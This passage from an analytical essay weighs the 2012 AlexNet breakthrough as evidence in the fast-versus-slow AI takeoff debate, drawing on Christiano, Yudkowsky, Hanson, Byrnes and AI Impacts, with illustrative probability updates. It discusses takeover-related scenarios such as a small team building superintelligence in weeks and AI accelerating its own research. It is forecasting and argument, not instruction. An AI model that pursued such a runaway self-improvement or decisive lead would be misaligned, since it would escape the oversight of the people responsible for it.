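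In year 4 the new method is 0.9 points behind, so nobody has switched. In year 5 it is 4.2 points ahead and 53% of teams have switched. In year 6 it is 7.8 points ahead and 98% have. If nobody publishes a score for the new method until year 6, the share of teams using it jumps from zero to 98% at once. The costs are made up, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them, as long as most teams look at the same scoreboard and face similar costs. In the real contest, AlexNet's advantage was 9.8 points.

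A gradualist can reply that the rush of 2013 is evidence of when researchers noticed convolutional networks, not of a jump in the technology. If people ignore a method for years, the date they notice it is weak evidence of how fast it was improving. Convolutional networks already existed before the 2012 contest. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* quotes LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, as saying that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" these networks until the contest.

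The reply is a good answer to anyone who treats the change in the field's opinion as a change in the technology. It is a weaker defence of slow takeoff, because Christiano's version of slow takeoff includes claims about observers. He expects people "to see AGI coming and to invest heavily", where AGI means AI with general abilities like a human's. He also expects powerful AI to arrive in a world where strange things are already happening and people are probably already alarmed. If observers tend to pay little attention until there is a dramatic result, those claims are doubtful even if the technology improves smoothly.

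Attention also affects how fast the technology improves. The number of teams across all the contest's tasks rose to 24 in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and to 36 in 2014. The faster progress of those years came partly from the people and money that the 2012 result had attracted, so the sudden adoption may have caused some of the change in slope.

### Hanson's doubts about the boom

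Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, thought people were making too much of the rush into deep learning. In his 2016 post *This AI boom will also bust*, he asked readers to imagine an innovation that makes all kinds of pipes cheaper. The total benefit could exceed everything we now spend on pipes, and if most of the value of pipes comes from many small uses, most of the gain would too. An innovation that improves only the very largest pipes would do much less good overall. He feared that deep learning was an innovation of the second kind. ImageNet supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs, and few organisations have anything like that for the problems they want to solve.

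In the LessWrong discussion of *This AI boom will also bust*, one commenter reported spending a summer on neural networks, nearly all of it finding good training data. The commenter thought the previous method would have worked as well with data that good, and run faster. Another asked whether the boom would bust or instead give way to more general systems that needed less labelled data.

Hanson's view of the boom follows from the gradualism he defended in 2008. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks academic progress, measured by how often people cite each paper, does not come in large lumps in any field. He thought this AI boom looked no different from the outside than earlier ones, and that AI was unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning.

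Hanson has been wrong about the bust so far, since companies spend far more on AI in 2026 than they did when he wrote. The second commenter came closer, because language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, although they need far more of it than the comment anticipated. But Hanson's distinction between a change in what researchers use and a change in what the economy produces still applies to 2012. Even if the rush of 2013 counts as a small takeoff, almost nobody outside the field would have noticed it.

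### What late adoption is evidence for

Steady improvement followed by sudden adoption fits both views, so it should move someone undecided between them only slightly. Yudkowsky can say that the slightly worse version made no difference until the exciting one arrived. Christiano can repeat that vision was a small field in 2012, and add that dozens of teams shared the gains within two years. The short lead favours Christiano somewhat more, since a local takeoff needs a leader who stays in front, though the lead might have lasted longer if the leader had not given its method away.

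The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that warning can come late. Hanson may be right that important technologies rarely arrive without warning signs, and in this case there were signs in early 2011. Vision researchers were specialists who cared about exactly these scores, and switching required little more than a graphics card and a willingness to give up their own methods. Most of them still waited for a result that beat those methods on their own test. In an AI takeoff, governments and the public would follow the research less closely and would find it harder to change course.

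The reaction in 2012 was quick and, for the purpose of recognising images, sensible. Companies took about two months to respond and researchers about a year. The episode therefore doesn't fully support Yudkowsky's pessimism about late responses. He points out that the world saw Covid arrive in fairly predictable waves and still did not build many more vaccine factories, so even an obvious emergency may not produce a sensible reaction. Whether the speed of the 2012 response is enough depends on how much can happen in a year.

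## How much 2012 can tell us about more powerful AI

Other teams needed about a year to overtake the Toronto group, which was three people with two graphics cards. The AI industry of 2026 spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Christiano thinks this difference in scale matters a great deal, because he expects jumps to get smaller as a field gets bigger. If he is right, 2012 could have been a real jump and still be a poor guide to more powerful AI.

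### Money and the size of jumps

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano says that people find it easier to improve things that nobody has spent much money on. He separately predicts that they will spend enormous sums on every technology that matters for powerful AI, until the main limit is the supply of skilled workers. In 2021 he guessed that AI research cost about $10 billion a year and computer hardware research about $100 billion, and he was betting on a future figure in the trillions. He thinks nobody could surprise an industry with trillions of dollars of past research behind it the way DeepMind surprised the world of Go.

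A simple model shows why size might matter. Suppose a field makes $n$ independent advances in a year, and the standard deviation of a single advance is $c$ times its average size. The standard deviation of the year's total progress, as a fraction of the average year's progress, is then

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If $c$ is 2 and the field makes four advances a year, the fraction is 1, so a year with double the usual progress is not unusual. With 400 advances a year, the fraction falls to 0.1, and such a year would be ten standard deviations above the average. The 2011 ImageNet contest had four teams in the classification task, so it was much closer to the first case.

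The model fails if a few advances are worth more than all the rest together. A critic of Christiano, commenting on his debate with Yudkowsky, thought the effects of innovations are that uneven. The critic's example was the Manhattan Project, which might look like a small jump when averaged over all military technology, even though the branch it changed had an outsized effect on the world.

Yudkowsky's usual counterexample is AlphaGo. Christiano answers that people "pull an AlphaGo" when a large laboratory enters a field where the best results used to come from individual programmers. This can happen only once in a field, and an industry can be past that point without spending trillions. He would have predicted the strength of AlphaGo's successor by plotting playing strength against research spending and seeing what the curve implied for a move from one programmer to a large DeepMind team.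 On this view, a jump in spending produced the jump in playing strength, which he puts at a few years of progress.

The hardware fits this only partly. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* reports that the smallest version of AlphaGo played with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics card. A rival program, Crazy Stone, used slightly fewer processors and no graphics cards, and the biggest version of Facebook's program used 64 graphics cards. So another large company was already working on Go, and the smallest AlphaGo did not have much more hardware than its rivals during a game. DeepMind's advantage probably lay in its people and in the computation it used for training, which these figures leave out.

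AlexNet reversed the pattern of AlphaGo, in which a large laboratory moved into a field of lone programmers. Xerox and NEC had already entered the contest, and Google had trained a network on ImageNet pictures with 16,000 processor cores. Then three people from a university won the 2012 contest with equipment that a hobbyist could buy. The task had adequate funding by the standards of the time, but hardly anyone had spent money on the method. Christiano's explanation of AlphaGo therefore doesn't cover AlexNet. His other explanation for big wins, that a faster-improving method overtakes the old one, fits better, though he bets that such methods usually first appear while they are still slightly worse.

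The scale has changed a lot since then. Each of AlexNet's cards could do at most about 1.6 trillion calculations a second, so six days of training on two cards came to no more than

$$2\times(1.6\times10^{12})\times(6\times86{,}400)\approx1.7\times10^{18}$$

calculations. OpenAI's GPT-4, which probably did most of its training in 2022, needed about $2\times10^{25}$, according to an estimate that Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes in *Foom & Doom 1*. That is at least twelve million times as many, and developers have gone further since.

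Christiano also says his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, because one buyer could then be far ahead before others had time to react. Spending has grown very quickly in the 2020s, but nowhere near tenfold in one year. Christiano's picture of trillions in investment and revenue sounded "pretty darn prohibited" to Yudkowsky under his own model, since he expected regulators to stop AI from earning much. Spending is now in the hundreds of billions, a good part of the way to Christiano's figure.

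Christiano gives another rule that can be applied to 2012. He says he is surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost, but not when it produces ten times its cost in a case chosen because it worked. Google had given the Toronto group $600,000 for research before it bought the group's company for $44 million, over 70 times as much. But the $600,000 leaves out salaries, public grants and decades of earlier work on neural networks. If the real cost was four or five million dollars, the ratio drops to about ten. The sale is at most a mild surprise by this rule, and it involves much smaller sums than the ones Christiano's argument is about.

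### Which field was neglected

Yudkowsky doubts that we can learn much from total spending, because the money can go to the wrong part of a field. He says other companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but this made no difference because no other team of about 15 people with access to a company's chips was trying to build a system like that. He thinks Christiano's theory has to rule out somebody putting a billion dollars into an unusual area of AI before anyone else has put in a hundred million. AlexNet came from such an area, on a much smaller budget.

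Almost any breakthrough can be said to come from an area where few people work, if the area is defined narrowly enough. The critic who raised this problem about early flight also imagined a small group reaching powerful AI with some new "Technology X". A defender of Christiano could say afterwards that many people worked on AI but few worked on Technology X, so a jump was what we should have expected. The same argument could be made about AlexNet, and a theory that fits whether or not a jump happens gets no support from 2012.

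A stricter approach is to define a field by its goal, as Christiano usually does. He says that if a goal is obviously very valuable, many people will work on it and try many approaches. By that definition, the field in 2012 was image recognition, and people were trying several approaches, but very few were trying the one that won. His other defence, that vision was a small area, is a claim about money and does not depend on how the field is defined.

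Another participant suggested looking at the average return on startups, including those that fail. Small startups often beat large companies, which seems to contradict the idea that crowded fields move smoothly. If startups as a group earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, the gradual view would be hard to defend. If they earned 10%, they would look like ordinary risky investments. The critic replied that this only shows that *expected* progress is smooth, and actual progress can still jump. The critic is right about 2012. Anyone who bet on neural networks for photographs in the 1990s would have waited a long time for a return, and a sensible average over all such bets might have been unremarkable, but the winning error rate still fell by more than a third in one contest.

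The choice of historical cases causes a similar problem. Astral Codex Ten mocks such comparisons with an imagined argument that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and turtles are slow. Even a serious comparison can give an odd result. If evolution's history began 500 million years ago and AI's began in 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year of AI research. A chimpanzee-level AI probably could not double the world economy, so the comparison implies a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, but Astral Codex Ten admits that it is forced.

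The 2012 breakthrough is in some ways a better reference case than the evolution of humans from apes or the first nuclear reactor. It concerns AI, the winning method belongs to the same family as today's systems, and the ImageNet contest published scores every year. But people remember 2012 because it was dramatic, so treating it as typical of AI means choosing the case after seeing the result. Other fields that switched to neural networks in the same decade, such as question answering, had no visible break in their progress.

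Christiano answers the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution was not aiming at science or technology. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it hires salespeople, its sales go from nearly nothing to millions of units overnight. A company that cares about profit would not make this mistake, and Christiano expects AI companies to care about it.

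The vision researchers of 2012 did care about their scores, but they still missed a large gain for a year or two after the photographs and the graphics card were both available, or somewhat longer if earlier cards would have been good enough. That delay is long in an AI race but almost nothing on the timescale of evolution.

### How long a lead lasts

Christiano also expects competition to erode leads when there is a lot of money to be made. In 2021 he applied this to Nvidia, whose graphics cards do most of the computation in AI. He thought Nvidia was selling them at about a tenfold markup, and that its lead had been worth little in the past because it had not sold many cards. He didn't expect the lead to last, and pointed to Google, which had caught up quickly with its own chips. He predicted that Nvidia would fall relative to other companies with a stake in AI, but admitted that he had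 just lost the same bet, since his other chip stocks had risen 50% over the year and Nvidia had risen 70%.

Nvidia has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world, so the prediction failed. Christiano could correctly reply that Nvidia is a supplier to the AI race rather than a runaway leader in it, since it sells its chips to anyone who can pay. But his argument was about what competitors do when the reward for catching up is large. The reward for catching up with Nvidia became enormous, and Nvidia still stayed ahead for years. The Toronto group's lead ended after one year, in a field with much less money, so the size of the reward does not by itself determine how long a lead lasts.

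AlexNet was easy to copy because its makers published the method and the code. Rivals cannot easily copy both a chip design and the software that thousands of programmers have learned to use. Companies that build AI models seem to have shorter leads than Nvidia's, and several now release systems of roughly similar ability within months of one another. Some also publish models that anyone can download and study. But these leads are measured only by released products. Christiano said in 2021 that most technologies that seemed to come out of nowhere were coming from big private projects. A company might put 20 person-years into a system before announcing it, so outsiders would see a jump where the company had seen steady improvement. He thought such cases were becoming rarer.

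### A new method from a small group

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain computes, thinks the amount of money in today's AI industry is mostly irrelevant. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, and that someone will eventually find a different method, closer to what the human brain does. He believes intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet. His evidence is that the instructions for building a brain fit into a rather small genome, and that evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any further change to the brain's design.

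He guesses that training a human-level system with the new method will take about one gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. He expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the point where the method first does something impressive and superintelligence. He says the same gap is millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario for a takeoff based on language models. He expects the gap to last zero to two years, so a one-year lead like the Toronto group's could last for most of the takeoff.

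Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a rough formula that makes his reasoning clearer:

$$\text{rate of improvement}=\frac{\text{effort applied}}{\text{difficulty of further improvement}}$$

Most people who expect a fast takeoff from language models think that progress will get much harder but that AI systems will add effort even faster. Byrnes thinks progress will be easy once somebody has the right method, so it would be fast even if effort stayed the same.

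He concedes that technologies that could make a great deal of money rarely have sudden breakthroughs that people could have made many years earlier. The exceptions he lists are the "torpedo" baseball bat that became popular in 2025, wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, more doubtfully, nuclear chain reactions. He doubts the last because nobody could have built an atomic pile without several decades of nuclear physics. He answers that a missing piece of understanding may be holding up AI in the same way. He adds that the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, has carried a million-dollar prize for years, and that a proof could be short even if it is hard to find.

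He does not use AlexNet as an example. He mentions 2012 only when discussing how soon the new method might arrive. He says all of deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012, to show how much can change in 13 years. That supports a claim about timelines, and it would be wrong to quote him as saying that 2012 is evidence for a sudden takeoff.

AlexNet's win partly fits Byrnes's theory, since it used two gaming cards and a method that most specialists had considered marginal a year earlier. The progress that followed fits much less well. AlexNet made about three times as many mistakes as the better of the two trained human annotators, and no winning system beat that person until 2015. Reaching that level on this narrow task took three more contests and the work of dozens of teams, probably a good deal more than 30 person-years. Byrnes answers that networks like AlexNet learned from human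 labels, as language models learn from human text, while his imagined method would learn more like AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself board games from scratch. He says it took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player, and very little extra to get it far beyond.

In a long reply under the essay, a respondent disputes most of this, mainly by applying Christiano's objection to a new method. The respondent argues that people will combine a weaker version of the method with language models before anyone has the complete one, so its early gains will blend into existing trends. The respondent also thinks the first version that works will probably need enormous amounts of computation, and expects someone to automate much of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

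In 2012 the expensive version did come first. Google's network, trained on 16,000 processor cores, gave strong results on ImageNet pictures some months before AlexNet did better with two graphics cards. The two systems faced different tests, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the order the respondent expects is realistic and that the second step can follow the first in much less than a year.

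The respondent also doubts that a simple core means a short development time. The core of modern language models can be explained in a guide of about 30 pages, yet it took years of research to get from the idea to the systems we have. On a smaller scale, several teams in the 2013 contest did worse than AlexNet even though they had its recipe and code.

The two sides disagree about the numbers for AlphaZero. The respondent estimates that ten times more computation raised the Go program's skill by two to four standard deviations of human players' skill, so going from a skilled player to one far above the best human took roughly 30 to 300 times more computation. If Byrnes is right that training starts on one gaming card, 300 times more computation would take 300 cards, which a small company could buy quickly. We therefore can't use the estimate to settle the argument without knowing how much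 computation the first version needs.

The respondent gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-funded group has built powerful AI. The 3% applies only to this two-week version, whereas Byrnes allows up to two years. The respondent also considers a sudden change of method or algorithm worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress, and puts its probability at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research and about 20% at any point before extreme superintelligence. AlexNet was about three to six years ahead of its trend. The respondent adds that people working on AI safety tend to underrate such jumps.

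### AI that does AI research

AlexNet could only sort photographs into categories. In many takeoff scenarios, the danger comes from AI that can write code for its successor, which AlexNet could not do. This is the biggest difference between the 2012 breakthrough and the takeoff people want to predict.

The argument in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* is that human brains do most of the world's inventing and hardly improve from one generation to the next, while AI could work on improving itself. Each step would make the next one a little easier. No single step would strictly be a jump, but if the growth rate rose fast enough, people would experience the whole process as one. Astral Codex Ten cites Yudkowsky's example of minds that run a million times faster than ours. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange to expect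 them to need another 18 months for the next generation of chips. Other limits would matter by then, such as the time it takes to build a factory.

AI Impacts answers that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate everything else. After 2012, good results attracted people and money, which led to better results, until progress slowed after 2015. This loop depended on a limited number of human researchers, who had to hear the news, change jobs and train. It could be read as an ordinary loop that died out, which would support AI Impacts, or as one that lacked the self-improving AI Yudkowsky worries about.

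Christiano accepts the loop and tries to say when it begins to matter. His marker is the point at which AI makes people and AI together twice as productive at further AI research. If the first doubling takes a year, the next might take six months and the one after that three. Continuing the pattern gives

$$12+6+3+1.5+\dots=24\ \text{months}$$

The first three doublings take 21 months, and all the rest fit into the next three months. Real limits would cut the series short, but the arithmetic shows how a process with no jumps can still end abruptly. Growth would also speed up visibly for more than a year beforehand, which Christiano thinks people will notice and respond to.

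AI models now write a large share of the code at the companies that develop them, so the first part of the loop exists in 2026. How much it matters depends on everything else in research that AI does not speed up. If a fraction $p$ of the work is programming and AI makes programming $s$ times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

When half the work is programming and AI does it ten times faster, the work as a whole goes about 1.8 times faster. If the programming took no time at all, the speedup would be only 2. A company can therefore have AI write nearly all its code and barely reach Christiano's marker. Yudkowsky similarly asked whether a doubling would count if journal editors were as slow as ever. Christiano said he meant total output with all the real bottlenecks included, and that he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers always turned out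 to be the limit. Yudkowsky also doubts that anybody can measure the speed of AI progress well enough to tell whether the marker has been reached. He felt that progress was faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020, but could not say what exactly had been faster.

Christiano does think a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or for some outside reason can't, and then one day become willing or able. The gains they had missed would arrive all at once. The vision researchers who ignored graphics cards before 2012 are a small example, although nobody had forbidden them to use the cards. Today's AI companies are trying hard to use AI in their own research, so a similar delay looks less likely for them, but a long safety pause at one company or in one country could cause one.

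The missing loop matters less to Byrnes. He thinks an AI that could do excellent AI research would already be extremely capable at almost everything else, so the important change would come before the loop started.

### How rare large jumps are

AI Impacts found that, on measures people naturally care about, technologies rarely make sudden jumps equal to more than about ten years of progress at the earlier rate. When it wrote the page, it had verified around five such jumps and knew of several more likely ones. It didn't count jumps from zero to one, such as the first scooter of a new model, which is an infinite but uninformative increase in the number of those scooters. It found none of the arguments for a large jump near human-level AI strong enough to raise its estimate above this very low rate, though it regards the question as open.

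One of those arguments, which resembles Byrnes's, is that if intelligence is simple, somebody might discover it in one step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare, so simplicity can't usually cause them. It would change its mind if strong evidence showed that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps that researchers had overlooked.

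Others think the base rate is higher. One commenter on a later instalment of the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate reviewed the histories of 50 technologies, from ceramics to wind power, and judged that 12 of them (24%) contained a big jump. These included aviation, nuclear weapons, printing, aluminium and, more doubtfully, the transistor. Another participant accepted 24% as reasonable for a jump at *some* point in a technology's history but questioned several entries. For example, the type of transistor on the list was at first slower and less reliable than its rivals, and computing power per dollar kept growing at about the same rate when it appeared. A third said the relevant chance was much smaller, because the question is whether AI will jump at one particular moment.

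The last objection makes a large difference. If a technology has a 24% chance of a big jump over a century, spread evenly, the chance in any given decade is

$$1-0.76^{1/10}\approx2.7\%$$

The chance of a jump may not be spread evenly. Many of the jumps on the list came when something first worked at all, and people who think powerful AI will be a new kind of thing would expect a jump at that point too.

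AI Impacts says it would raise its estimate for powerful AI if recent AI progress included at least one substantial jump on a measure that people had already been working on. Such a jump would raise the observed rate, and it would also suggest that the popular expectation of sudden AI progress had some basis, even if nobody could argue for it well. AlexNet clearly improved a measure that people had been working on, since several laboratories had been trying to lower that error rate. On the official scores, its improvement was too small to count as a substantial jump, though a slightly different 2011 result would make it large enough. AI Impacts wrote the condition with AlphaZero in mind and added that a single jump among many areas of AI might not raise the estimate by much.

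### An illustrative update

It is possible to put all this into numbers, as long as nobody takes the numbers too seriously. The one-third chance of fast takeoff that Astral Codex Ten attributes to Christiano is a convenient starting point. In a comment on his debate with Yudkowsky he put it at about 30%, with 10% to 20% for something as extreme as Yudkowsky's own scenario. Suppose a reader starts from one third. The odds are then 1 to 2, or 0.5. Evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if takeoff will be fast, divided by its probability if takeoff will be slow:

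$$\text{new odds}=0.5\times\frac{P(\text{2012}\mid\text{fast})}{P(\text{2012}\mid\text{slow})}$$

If a reader thinks something like 2012 had a 55% chance of happening in a world heading for a fast takeoff and a 50% chance in one heading for a slow takeoff, those estimates give a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Estimates of 60% and 40% give a ratio of 1.5. These percentages are invented for illustration. The table also shows the result if the evidence favors a slow takeoff.

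| Likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability of fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 in favour of fast | 0.75 | 43% |
| 1.1 in favour of fast | 0.55 | 35% |
| 1.1 in favour of slow | 0.45 | 31% |
| 1.5 in favour of slow | 0.33 | 25% |

The lower ratio seems more reasonable for the episode as a whole. The size of the first win slightly favours the fast view, but other teams caught up within a year, which favours the slow one. A ratio of 1.5 would suit someone who cares mainly about how few specialists expected the result.

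The calculation applies to somebody who arrived at one third without considering AlexNet. Christiano knew about 2012 when he gave his estimate, so multiplying it by a ratio for 2012 would count the same evidence twice.

Other evidence probably deserves more weight than the 2012 breakthrough. The respondent who gave the 3% estimate thinks the huge recent investment in AI favours the gradual view by about two to one, because the gradual view predicted it and the small-team scenario did not predict it either way. That ratio was meant for Byrnes's version of a sudden takeoff, which is narrower than Christiano's definition. Applying it to Christiano's definition anyway, along with the generous ratio of 1.5 for 2012, gives odds of $0.5\times1.5\div2=0.375$ and lowers the probability of a fast takeoff from 33% to 27%.
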